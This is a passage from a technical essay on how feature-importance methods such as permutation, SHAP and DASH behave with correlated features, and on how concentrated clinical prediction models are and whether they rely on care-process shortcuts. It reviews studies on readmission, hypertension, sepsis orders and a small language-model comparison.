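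Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 observations of ten features with known effects. Five of the features had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five were correlated at 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three in importance, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking was correct in a linear model, because it extrapolates along the same straight line that generated the data. Importance is therefore inflated only when features are correlated and the model is flexible, and clinical tree ensembles are flexible models trained on correlated features.

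A second simulation shows where the inflation comes from. The outcome depended only on the first of two correlated features, and the training data lay along a diagonal band, with no observations where one feature was high and the other low. In those empty corners, each tree in the forest reused its prediction from one end of the band or the other. Shuffling only the irrelevant feature still moved many observations into the corners, so the predictions changed a lot. The forest does depend on that feature in the corners, but few real patients would have those combinations of values.

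One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among patients whose other features are similar. In the toy model A + B, this lowers the importance of B from 2 to 0.38, exactly twice the figure obtained by removing B. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) considers both conditional shuffling and removal suitable for testing whether a feature adds information to the others. It leaves open which is better in practice, since conditional shuffling requires a model of how the features depend on one another and removal requires a new prediction model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes other ways to restrict the shuffling and reports that they reduce or eliminate the extrapolation.

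### SHAP can credit a feature the model never uses

In the last row of the table, observational SHAP gives B 0.86 of the 1.9 points, even though the model, 1.9A, does not include B. This happens because observational SHAP computes v(S) by filling in unknown features with values typical of patients who share the known ones. Knowing B therefore makes a high A more likely and raises the expected prediction by 1.71. B gets that amount when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, which averages to 0.86. Interventional SHAP fills in unknown features regardless of the known ones, so a feature that the model does not use gets exactly zero.

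In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues showed that observational SHAP can assign importance to a feature the model does not use. Using data from 25,535 people in the American health survey NHANES, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model had an AUROC of 0.772. Body mass index was not an input, and interventional SHAP assigned it no importance. Observational SHAP assigned it some, and assigned less to the four inputs, because body mass index is correlated with them.

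Someone who saw only the observational chart could conclude that the model relies on patients' body mass index. But Chen and colleagues do not consider the observational version a mistake, and they ran two experiments to show what each version is good for. In the first, loan applicants could lower a model's estimate of their default risk far more by changing the features that interventional SHAP ranked highest than by changing those that observational SHAP ranked highest. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and observational SHAP identified more of the 40 than interventional SHAP did. Interventional SHAP is therefore the better choice for auditing a particular clinical model, and observational SHAP for studying the disease.

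The interventional version also has a drawback, because filling in features independently creates the same impossible patients as shuffling. SHAP values also depend on the software. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (2021) compared the common TreeSHAP method with an alternative on other NHANES mortality data, and found that TreeSHAP gave age values about 50% larger for some patients. The two methods also gave different features the largest value. A report that age had the highest SHAP value is therefore incomplete unless it names the version used.

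### From importances to a measure of concentration

Dividing each feature's importance by the total gives shares that add up to 1. Unlike a ranking, these shares show how concentrated the model's reliance is. The simplest summary is the top-k share, which is the sum of the k largest shares, for example the largest three. It depends on the choice of k and ignores how the importance is spread within the top k.

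The effective number of features uses all the shares:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares).

The effective number of features is n when n features have equal shares, and 1 when a single feature has the entire share. Suppose a model has 13 features with shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and ten of 0.02. The squared shares sum to 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.004 = 0.304, so the effective number is 1/0.304, or about 3.3. The top-three share is 80%.

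The effective number of features can also be calculated for a single patient's prediction. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) measures how concentrated an explanation is by dividing the sum of the absolute SHAP values by the square root of the sum of their squares. Squaring that ratio gives the effective number of features.

The effective number of features depends on the importance measure, even when the features are uncorrelated. Take a linear model with two independent features of equal variance and coefficients of 1 and 0.5. Mean absolute SHAP values are proportional to the coefficients, so the shares are 0.67 and 0.33 and the effective number is 1.8. Permutation importance under squared error is proportional to the squared coefficients, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the effective number is about 1.5. Comparing the concentration of two published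 models makes sense only if both papers used the same measure.

Dividing the effective number by the total number of features causes another problem. Adding 100 features that the model never uses leaves the effective number at 3.3 but lowers the ratio from 25% to 3%, so the model looks far more concentrated even though its predictions have not changed.

### Why correlated features must be grouped first

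The feature with a share of 0.5 might instead enter the model as five near-copies with shares of 0.1 each, for example if the hospital records the same blood pressure as the latest, mean, lowest, highest and first value of the shift. The squared shares then sum to 5 × 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.004 = 0.104, so the effective number of features rises from 3.3 to about 9.6. The top-three share falls from 80% to 40%. By either measure, the model seems to draw on much broader evidence, although it uses the same information as before.

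An algorithm that happened to use only one of the five copies would still score 3.3. Two models with nearly identical predictions could thus differ threefold in measured concentration. Developers therefore have to group correlated features before they calculate shares. The method of grouping depends on the measure:

- For SHAP, add up the values within a group for each patient, keeping their signs, and only then take absolute values. If two near-copies contribute +0.3 and −0.3 to a patient's prediction, the group contributes nothing, but adding absolute values would give 0.6.
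- For permutation importance, shuffle the whole group together, so that each patient receives another patient's complete set of values.
- For removal, delete the whole group and retrain.

In the toy case, grouping A and B removes most of the disagreement. Removing the pair increases the error by 3.8 for the model A + B and by 3.61 for the model 1.9A. Shuffling the pair increases it by 7.6 and 7.22. For the patient with A = B = 1, the group's SHAP values add up to 2 and 1.9, whichever of the two versions of SHAP is used. By every measure, both models now depend on lactate to about the same degree.

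Grouping also has theoretical support. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features cannot represent some very simple functions when the data contain just one group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for attributions to groups.

But grouping can also hide a shortcut. The lactate level and the number of lactate tests are likely to be correlated, because doctors repeat the test when the first result is bad. A program that groups features by correlation alone might combine them and report that the model relies on "lactate", when it relies on how often doctors ordered the test. It is safer to group only features that record the same kind of thing, so that physiological measurements stay separate from records of what staff did. The correlation cut-off is also arbitrary, so the effective number should be calculated at more than one cut-off.

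### What a SHAP value leaves open about a model's behaviour

Even the right version of SHAP, applied to sensible groups, may not show how a model's prediction would respond to a change in the patient. For example, two models that use only lactate might both predict an average risk of 10%, and both predict 10% for a patient with a lactate of 2.5. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the patient's prediction minus the average, so it is zero for both models. Yet the first model may predict 10% for any lactate from 2 to 5, while the second model's prediction jumps to 40% at 2.6.

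Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and when a model is a plain sum of one-feature functions, each feature must get what its own function would get alone. SHAP has both. Suppose someone tries to tell from a feature's attribution whether the model responds to small changes in that feature. If the possible models are flexible enough, then for any decision rule

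specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than guessing. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the patient and then adjusts them far away until their attributions match.

The theorem concerns the worst case and does not apply to linear models, whose SHAP values reveal the coefficients. Its formal conditions fit neural networks with continuous inputs better than tree ensembles, though the lactate example works as well with step-shaped curves. It also concerns single patients, so an average over thousands of patients may still be informative.

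Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction of the effect at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used attributions to judge whether predictions were sensitive to a feature and whether raising it would raise the prediction. SHAP performed close to random guessing on both tasks, and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data. They recommend the more direct method of changing the feature many times and recording the model's output.

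Explanations of image models can mark a feature as important even when it was uninformative in training. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs after stamping a watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. These networks relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it appeared equally often on both animals. They also trained networks on pictures where the watermark was uninformative or absent. Five attribution methods, including a form of SHAP, marked the watermark as important for all three kinds of network. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its measured importance, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

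A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. The figures do not apply directly to tree ensembles trained on hospital records, where interventional SHAP gives exactly zero to a feature that no tree uses. But they weaken the common argument that SHAP must work because it has found shortcuts before. A method that highlights every conspicuous mark will also highlight the ones a network relies on.

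Explanations can also mislead by being persuasive. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review 3,735 cases with one of eight versions of SHAP or with no explanation. Explanations consistently made them more confident, but no version made their decisions more accurate. Doctors might respond differently, but a hospital should not assume that showing SHAP values next to a risk score will help staff notice when the score is wrong.

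### Averaging SHAP values over many models

Importance rankings can also change when developers retrain a model with a different random seed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are near-copies, no ranking can be at once faithful (it follows the importances in the model it describes), stable (it is the same for every equally good model) and complete (it puts every pair of features in order). If one good model relies more on feature A and another relies more on feature B, a complete ranking has to put one of the features first, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. They found unstable importances in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

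The proposed fix is DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). It trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings and keeps those that predict almost as well as the best. It then selects up to 30 of these that use the features as differently as possible and averages their SHAP values. The averaging tends to cancel out each model's arbitrary reliance on one feature over its near-copies.

Caraker and colleagues measured stability as the average rank correlation between the feature importances from 50 repeated runs, where 1 means every run gives the same ranking. They compared DASH with the usual practice of tuning several models and explaining the best one, and with seed averaging, which trains 30 models that differ only in their random seeds.

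| Data | Best single model | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer, 30 features | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| California house prices, 8 features | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The breast cancer dataset has 21 pairs of features with correlations above 0.9, and retraining the best single model reordered its feature ranking almost completely. Most of the improvement in stability came from averaging itself, since averaging over seeds alone already reached 0.862. On the linear simulated data, the elaborate selection of models added nothing to stability, and on the house price data the gain over a single model was not statistically significant. A developer who only wants a reproducible ranking can probably average over different seeds and skip the model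 selection.

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging the models' predictions and then calculating importances for the combined model, rather than averaging the importances of separate models. According to the paper, averaging importances reduces random variation but leaves each model's own prediction error in place, whereas a combined model usually has a smaller error. This matters for removal and permutation importance, which are differences between errors. For SHAP, the two approaches give largely the same result. A SHAP value is an average of differences between expected predictions, so averaging the SHAP values of 30 models gives the SHAP values of their averaged prediction, provided that all use the same reference patients.

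DASH also comes with a diagnostic, the Feature Stability Index. For each patient, it takes the standard deviation of a feature's SHAP values across the models. It averages these over the patients and divides by the feature's importance:

FSI = mean standard deviation across models / mean absolute SHAP value.

A high value means that the feature's importance varies among equally good models. In the simulations at a correlation of 0.9, the index averaged 0.42 for features with a real effect and 1.64 for pure noise. Caraker and colleagues cite a correlation of about −0.99 between the index and true importance as evidence that the index works. But the formula divides by estimated importance, so unimportant features will tend to get high values anyway. Their plot divides features at the median of the index, so it labels about half of them unstable in any dataset, however stable the rankings are.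 The index is more useful for comparing features of similar importance than for flagging unstable features in general.

### A stable ranking can still describe an unsound model

Averaging feature importance across an ensemble may mislead a hospital that runs only one model. Suppose that model relies on the number of lactate tests, with an importance share of 0.5, and ignores the lactate level, while half the models in the ensemble do the reverse. The averaged ranking is perfectly reproducible, but it gives each feature about 0.25, which hides the fact that, of the two, the deployed model uses only the shortcut, the number of tests.

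A simulation by Caraker and colleagues shows a mild form of this. One feature determined the outcome, and a second was merely correlated with it at 0.9. The second feature got 6.8% of the importance in the best single model and 8.9% with DASH, which rose to 17.3% when the correlation was 0.95. They advise developers to record the deployed model's own SHAP ranking next to DASH's averaged ranking. The deployed model's ranking is more relevant for finding shortcuts, even if retraining would change it.

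Models can also agree on an unsound feature because they all learned from the same records. If the number of lactate tests is the best predictor of death in a hospital's records, all 200 models may rank it first, and the ranking's stability will then be close to 1.

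## How concentrated are clinical models in practice?

Recent clinical models differ widely in how concentrated they are. In one, four features account for more than 60% of the feature importance, while in another the top feature accounts for less than 10%. What the leading features record matters more than how concentrated the model is, and their names in papers can be misleading.

### One dominant block in a readmission model

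Najafi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV*, trained six kinds of model to predict at discharge which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a single American medical centre. The study covered 422,622 admissions of 176,901 adults, and 20.1% of the admissions were followed by a return within 30 days. Each admission had 23,430 features, most of them yes-or-no entries for particular diagnoses, procedures and drugs. The best model used LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program similar to XGBoost, and had an AUROC of 0.741 on patients who were not in its training data.

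Najafi and colleagues then divided the features into eight blocks and measured the importance of each block in four ways. They trained a model on the block alone, retrained the full model without it, summed its split gains, and shuffled its values. For this comparison they used a compressed version of the features, on which the full model scored 0.740. The table leaves out two blocks of broad disease categories, which contributed almost nothing.

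| Block (number of features) | AUROC alone | AUROC lost when removed | Share of gain | AUROC lost when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics (93) | 0.6985 | 0.0369 | 48.5% | 0.1117 |
| Drug ingredients (1,324) | 0.6576 | 0.0041 | 12.8% | 0.0192 |
| Diagnosis codes with no disease category (14,905) | 0.6569 | 0.0040 | 14.4% | 0.0142 |
| Narrow disease categories (5,413) | 0.6499 | 0.0049 | 8.5% | 0.0105 |
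| Laboratory tests by organ system (24) | 0.6273 | 0.0019 | 11.4% | 0.0227 |
| Procedures (527) | 0.6130 | 0.0013 | 4.3% | 0.0035 |

Demographics rank first on all four measures, but the second-ranked block is different on each. Drug ingredients come second when each block is used alone, narrow disease categories when blocks are removed, uncategorised diagnosis codes by gain, and laboratory tests by shuffling. If we convert each column to shares, the effective number of blocks is 3.4 by gain, 2.4 by shuffling and 2.0 by removal.

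Shuffling the demographic features lowers AUROC by three times as much as removing them and retraining. The model retrained on the remaining 23,337 features reaches an AUROC of 0.703, slightly better than the demographics alone. Either set of features would therefore support a model almost as good as the full one, even though the full model relies mainly on the 93 demographic features.

The block's name is also misleading. Besides age, race and marital status, the "demographics" include insurance, length of stay, admission type, where the patient came from and where they went afterwards. Najafi and colleagues attribute the block's dominance to admission type, insurance and length of stay, but they did not divide it further, so age's share of the 48.5% is unknown. This matters for judging whether the model relies on shortcuts, because admission types and discharge destinations, unlike age,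 depend partly on how a hospital organises its care. The outcome also counts planned returns for scheduled treatment as readmissions, and some of the administrative features may simply identify those patients.

### Is "shortcut" the right word for breast cancer markers?

In breast cancer subtyping, unlike in the readmission study, it is clear what the dominant features stand for, but there is dispute over whether relying on them is a fault. A laboratory test called PAM50 sorts breast tumours into five subtypes by the activity of 50 genes. Borges (2026), in *Auditing shortcut learning and misclassification in artificial intelligence-based breast cancer genomic subtyping*, set out to measure how far a model relies on routine clinical markers when it predicts these subtypes.

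Borges used 691 tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. The model, a multinomial logistic regression (logistic regression for more than two outcomes), predicted a tumour's subtype from five inputs: the patient's age, the tumour's stage, and whether the tumour tested positive for the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and HER2, a growth-factor receptor. Borges then switched one marker at a time from negative to positive for every patient, with the other inputs fixed, and averaged the change in the predicted probabilities. Switching HER2 raised the probability of the "HER2-enriched" subtype by 29 percentage points, and switching the progesterone receptor lowered the probability of the "basal-like" subtype by 34 points. The oestrogen receptor and age changed the probabilities by no more than about one point.

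The model uses receptor status in place of molecular data, which Borges calls shortcut learning. "Proxy" would be a better word, because none of the model's five inputs recorded gene activity. The markers also have a biological link to the subtypes, since the 50 genes that PAM50 measures include those that encode all three receptors. A HER2-positive tumour should therefore get a higher probability of being HER2-enriched in any hospital. By the causal definition, these markers are sound features as long as hospitals test for them in the same way. They could become shortcuts if, for example, laboratories used different cut-offs for a positive HER2 result.

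The model has only five inputs, so it is unsurprising that two of them dominate, and the result does not carry over to a network trained on thousands of genes. The negligible effect of the oestrogen receptor may be partly an artefact, because tumours usually test positive or negative for both hormone receptors together, and the regression may have attributed information that both carry to the progesterone receptor alone. Borges reports a measure of overall fit (a pseudo-R² of 0.396, where 0 means no better than knowing how common each subtype is) but no AUROC, calibration or count of misclassified tumours. The audit therefore shows how the predictions respond to the markers, but not that relying on them caused errors. A more informative experiment would give a model both gene activity and receptor status, and check which one its predictions match when the two indicate different subtypes.

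### When the inputs contain the answer

A model can also get most of its accuracy from variables that define the outcome. In *CardioMeta*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that identify people who currently have diabetes, hypertension or cardiovascular disease. In their data from the NHANES survey, a person counts as having hypertension if their blood pressure exceeds a threshold, they take blood pressure medication, or they report a diagnosis. A decision tree given blood pressure as an input can reproduce much of this definition with one or two splits. Its high AUROC would then show only that it had learned the threshold.

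Hossain and colleagues trained models on 18,742 participants and tested them on 8,914 from a later release of the survey, once with all the variables and once without those that define the disease in question. They removed blood pressure and blood pressure drugs for hypertension; blood sugar, HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) and diabetes drugs for diabetes; and the direct record of past disease for cardiovascular disease. Without these variables, the AUROC averaged over the three diseases fell from 0.902 to 0.832 for LightGBM and from 0.899 to 0.839 for CardioMeta, the researchers' own neural network.

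After the removal, the features the network relied on most differed by disease. According to its SHAP values, laboratory results and body measurements contributed most to the diabetes predictions. For hypertension, the top contributors were the remaining vital signs, medication and medical history, and demographics. For cardiovascular disease, they were medication and medical history, demographics, and laboratory results.

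A model that predicts hypertension from blood pressure is circular, because the disease is defined by a blood pressure threshold. Anyone who has the reading can compare it with the threshold without a model. Blood pressure is not a shortcut under the causal definition, because it predicts the label wherever doctors define the disease in the same way. A developer who looked only at the importance ranking might find it reassuring, since a doctor would expect blood pressure to be at the top of a hypertension model.

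The removal may also have been incomplete. CardioMeta uses one shared part of the network to summarise the inputs for all three diseases, and its description does not explain how HbA1c could reach the hypertension prediction through this part without also reaching the diabetes prediction. Other drugs in a patient's record may also reveal a diagnosis indirectly. Fully removing the inputs that reveal the diagnosis could therefore lower performance by more than 0.06 or 0.07.

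A predictor can also be circular because of when it was measured. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* (Afrifa-Yamoah, Peprah-Yamoah and colleagues, 2026) followed 13,519 men without hypertension to see who would receive a first prescription for blood pressure medication within ten years. For the 7,188 men who had answered at least three surveys, the researchers added six features describing changes over time, and the AUROC of their XGBoost model rose from 0.754 to 0.811. One feature accounted for the entire gain, and without it the AUROC was 0.753. That feature summarised the men's reports of high blood pressure across the surveys, including surveys taken after the researchers had started counting new cases. The researchers identified the problem and excluded this model from their main results, but a reader who saw only the higher AUROC could have concluded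 that long-term monitoring greatly improves prediction.

### How much accuracy a few features retain

To test whether a model needs all its features, developers often rank them, keep the top few and retrain. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning–based model*, did this for infections with a drug-resistant bacterium in 2,195 intensive care patients after surgery. Stenwig, Salvo Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of feature combinations on machine learning models*, predicted death in hospital for 73,210 intensive care patients from many American hospitals. *Machine learning prediction of PICC-associated thrombotic complications in critically ill patients* is about blood clots caused by a type of long intravenous catheter. *Nutritional indicator-based prediction model for esophagogastric variceal bleeding in cirrhosis* is about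 bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet and stomach. Afrifa-Yamoah and colleagues chose their six features by type instead of rank: age, body mass index in two forms, and administrative records of diabetes and of a family doctor's care plan.

| Outcome | Model | AUROC, all features | AUROC, few features | Share of AUROC above 0.5 retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant infection | Gradient boosting | 0.867 (19 features) | 0.867 (5) | 100% |
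| Hypertension within ten years | XGBoost | 0.771 (25) | 0.764 (6) | 97% |
| Death in hospital | XGBoost | 0.855 (41) | 0.823 (10) | 91% |
| Catheter-related clots | Random forest | 0.809 (29) | 0.745 (5) | 79% |
| Variceal bleeding | XGBoost | 0.839 (36) | 0.860 (10) | 106% |

The last column uses each model's AUROC above 0.5, because random guessing scores 0.5. The catheter paper instead divides the smaller model's AUROC by the full model's and reports that a model with 15 features retains 95.5% of the full model's performance. By that method, guessing would retain 62%. Measured from 0.5, the model with 15 features retains 88%. The bleeding model improved by 0.021 after 26 features were removed, perhaps because weak features had led it to overfit, though a difference of that size on one test set could also be chance.

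In the infection model, four features accounted for 61% of the total SHAP importance: days on a ventilator, days with a central venous catheter, length of stay in intensive care, and treatment with carbapenem antibiotics. All four describe the patient's care rather than the patient's condition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always establish whether the infection or the care came first, so some patients may have stayed longer because they were infected. Reducing a model to its top five features preserves its AUROC but does not fix this problem.

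A few features can retain most of a model's performance even when the full model spreads importance across many. In the full model of Stenwig and colleagues, age had the highest SHAP share at 9.7%, followed by ventilation (8.3%) and blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function (7.8%). The published shares give an effective number of features of about 21 out of 41. Yet ten features retained 91% of the full model's AUROC above 0.5.

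Stenwig and colleagues also trained models on 20,000 different sets of ten features, all drawn from the top twenty. The average AUROC was 0.811, and most sets scored between 0.80 and 0.83. The features ranked eleventh to twentieth scored 0.806, compared with 0.823 for the top ten. A set of three features (the patient's best movement response, heart rate and creatinine) scored 0.763, slightly better than the worst set of ten. Retraining on the top features therefore mainly measures how much the features overlap. It can show that a hospital could do without the dropped features, but not how heavily the original model relied on the remaining ones.

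Age ranks first in this model partly because it is a single feature, while other factors are split across several. Consciousness is split into eye, verbal and movement scores, whose shares add up to 13.3%. The shares of three features that reflect kidney function (blood urea nitrogen, creatinine and urine output) add up to 13.8%. Either group may well matter more than age, although these sums are upper limits because SHAP values within a group can partly cancel.

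Removing features by type can be more informative than removing them by rank. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) compared models that used everything a well-equipped emergency department records with models restricted to vital signs, as in a mass-casualty incident. XGBoost's score fell from 0.809 to 0.750, while a random forest's fell from 0.771 to 0.755. All of XGBoost's advantage came from features other than vital signs. A hospital would want to know whether those features mean the same thing in its own emergency department before choosing XGBoost over the random forest.

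Concentration can also vary between patients. *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data* (2026) measures how many features a model needs to classify a patient as it would with the complete record. The method infers the missing features from the known ones and checks whether the plausible risk scores all fall on the same side of the decision threshold. Models of prolonged ventilation and ten-year mortality needed half of the features or fewer for most patients. Patients whose risk is far from the threshold meet this standard easily. The method may also undervalue rare danger signs, because an unmeasured rare sign seems improbable when the rest of the record is normal.

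### Language models reading patient tables

A language model has learned from medical text, so it might rely on different features than a model trained only on one hospital's records. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, compared the language model Qwen 2.5 7B with XGBoost at identifying acute kidney injury in MIMIC-IV. They trained XGBoost on 8,000 admissions, and cutting its features from 321 to 50 did not change its performance. For 300 test patients, they prompted Qwen for a prediction and the five most important features, then compared those features with the five that had the largest SHAP values in XGBoost.

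The two lists shared about one feature per patient. However, Qwen's accuracy was 49%, no better than guessing. Four worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy to 68%, compared with 82% for XGBoost, but the lists still had little in common.

When Dasula and colleagues instead gave Qwen XGBoost's top five features for each patient, without worked examples, the overlap between the two models' feature lists rose from 0.145 to 0.658, where 1 means identical lists. Accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%. Qwen mostly repeated the features it had been given without changing its predictions. A language model's own list of important features is therefore poor evidence of what it relies on. The study was small and preliminary. Qwen 2.5 7B is also far weaker than current models, so its accuracy doesn't show how well they would perform.

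Changing the inputs gives better evidence. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) tested how well a language model predicts lung cancer survival when given only some groups of features. In one cohort of 1,562 patients, its c-index (the counterpart of the AUROC for survival times) was 0.72 with all the features and 0.70 with only those describing the state of the disease. A random survival forest, a tree ensemble for survival data, showed a similar pattern. In the same patients, it was least accurate with only demographics, when its typical error was 3.34 years, compared with 2.17 years with all features. Both models were thus highly concentrated on features that an oncologist would also consider first.

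### Does concentration simply reflect real risk?

Defenders of few-feature models can argue that a few features dominate because of the diseases themselves. Age predicts death, and the extent of a cancer predicts survival. In the intensive care study, sets of ten features that included age had a higher average AUROC than sets that did not. If a few strong causes account for most of the risk, an accurate model should rely on them, and a model that relied equally on every feature would be less accurate.

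The performance of simple regressions supports this argument. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, 2025) cites a 2019 review that found no AUROC advantage for machine learning over logistic regression across 145 carefully conducted comparisons. Hu attributes this to clinical tables, which tend to be small and noisy and to contain a few meaningful predictors with roughly linear effects. The Australian hypertension data fit this description. Logistic regression scored 0.769 with 25 features and 0.767 with six, against 0.771 for XGBoost with all 25. A six-feature regression is also easier to check and requires hospitals to collect fewer measurements.

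This is a good argument against treating concentration as a fault in itself, but the pattern does not always hold. On the same readmission features, logistic regression reached 0.705 and LightGBM 0.741. In the cardiometabolic study, logistic regression reached 0.787 without the defining variables, compared with 0.832 for LightGBM. Hu also argues that the better method depends on the data.

Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the features are sound. In the hypertension study, the outcome was a first prescription, so men with untreated high blood pressure counted as healthy. Men who already had a care plan from their family doctor were probably more likely to have their blood pressure checked. Logistic regression can learn this link as easily as XGBoost, so their agreement doesn't show whether the care plan predicts the disease or only its detection.

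The accuracy argument is weakest for rare conditions, because how a model ranks patients who have them barely affects the AUROC. In the earlier example of 10,000 invented patients, 1,000 die, including 20 of the 50 with severe low blood sugar. If a model ranks those 50 like typical survivors and has an AUROC of 0.80 for everyone else, its overall AUROC is 0.794. Moving all 50 to the top of the ranking would raise it to only 0.801. In the infection study, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.836 to 0.892, so a test of that size could easily miss such a difference. Stenwig and colleagues found that metastatic cancer, liver failure and AIDS had little importance in their full model, which they attribute to the rarity of these conditions. They also note that a feature with low average importance can still be highly relevant for a particular patient.

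## What if the dominant features record what clinicians have already done?

Care-process features record what staff have done, including test orders, the hour of a test, how often nurses check a patient's pulse, and calls for a specialist. Days on a ventilator and other records of care dominated Gao and colleagues' infection model. Care-process features predict outcomes well because clinicians act on what they notice. But a sepsis alert that depends on a doctor's order for blood cultures comes too late to warn that doctor.

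### How a doctor's suspicion enters the record

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) separates clinician-initiated data from all other hospital data. A laboratory test can produce both, since the decision to order an unusual test is clinician-initiated, while the result measures the patient. When a doctor orders a test for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) for someone with chest pain, the order alone is evidence of a possible heart attack. The order for a test that every patient gets on admission carries no such information.

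Yang and colleagues give a formula for how much of a doctor's judgement reaches the record through an order. It assumes that, for patients whose other recorded data are the same, the order depends on the outcome only through the doctor's suspicion:

If sepsis affects whether a clinician places an order only by making the clinician suspect it, then the difference in order rates between patients with and without sepsis is the product of two other differences. The first is how much more likely an order is when the clinician suspects sepsis, and the second is how much more likely clinicians are to suspect sepsis in patients who have it: P(order | sepsis) − P(order | no sepsis) = [P(order | suspicion) − P(order | no suspicion)] × [P(suspicion | sepsis) − P(suspicion | no sepsis)].

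Suppose doctors suspect sepsis in 70% of the patients who will develop it and in 10% of the others. They order blood cultures for 90% of the patients they suspect and 20% of the rest. They therefore order cultures for 69% of the patients who will develop sepsis and 27% of the others, and a model that uses only the order has an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.69 − 0.27)/2 = 0.71. The doctors' own suspicion has an AUROC of 0.80, so the model's score is a less accurate version of a judgement they have already made.

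At a hospital that takes blood cultures from every new patient, the first bracket is zero and the model's AUROC falls to 0.5, so the blood culture order is a shortcut when the model is used there. Yang and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumption, the model's output adds no information about the outcome beyond the doctor's judgement and the other inputs. The output could still be useful to someone who doesn't know the doctor is worried, such as a pharmacist.

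### Blood tests at night, asthma and hospital charges

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, compared the timing of laboratory tests with their results as predictors of three-year survival. Timing was the better predictor for about two thirds of the tests. In the best-known example, recounted by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, patients with an abnormal white blood cell count survived more often, on average, than patients whose count was normal but came from a test at an unusual time. Clinicians usually have a particular reason for ordering a blood count in the middle of the night.

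Treatment can even reverse the apparent effect of a disease. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models of pneumonia that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and treated them intensively. Such a model predicts how patients fare under the usual treatment, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how they would fare without it. If the hospital relied on the model, it would withdraw the care that had made the prediction correct.

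Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how accurate a model can be with almost nothing but records of what staff did. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using demographic details, facts known on arrival, and first-day charges for items such as an electrocardiogram, two blood cultures or an aspirin tablet. The inputs included no test results, vital signs or clinical notes. The table compares the networks' accuracy with that of published models that used full electronic records.

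| Outcome | AUROC, charges and admission data | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Measured from 0.5, the networks reached 78% to 89% of the full-record models' performance, even though the first day's charges cover only half an hour for a patient who arrives at 23:30 and the full-record models had 24 hours of data. The comparison is rough because the full-record models used data from 216,221 patients at two hospitals.

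The result shows that staff actions contain much of the information needed to predict these outcomes. The full-record models could therefore rely on those actions, but the result doesn't show that they do. Charges also indicate the diagnosis. A patient who gets aspirin, heparin and repeated troponin tests has probably had a heart attack, which is a sound medical reason to predict a higher risk of death.

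In a second experiment, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues predicted outcomes for heart attack patients only. Networks trained on earlier heart attack patients did better than networks trained on far more data from all admissions. The researchers suggest that the same clinical order means different things in different contexts, so what the staff did next can't be interpreted without knowing the diagnosis.

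They also describe how such a model could mislead a doctor. The doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test. The result is normal, so the doctor rules the condition out, but the predicted risk stays high because the order is still in the record. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why the risk is high.

### Available in time, but too late

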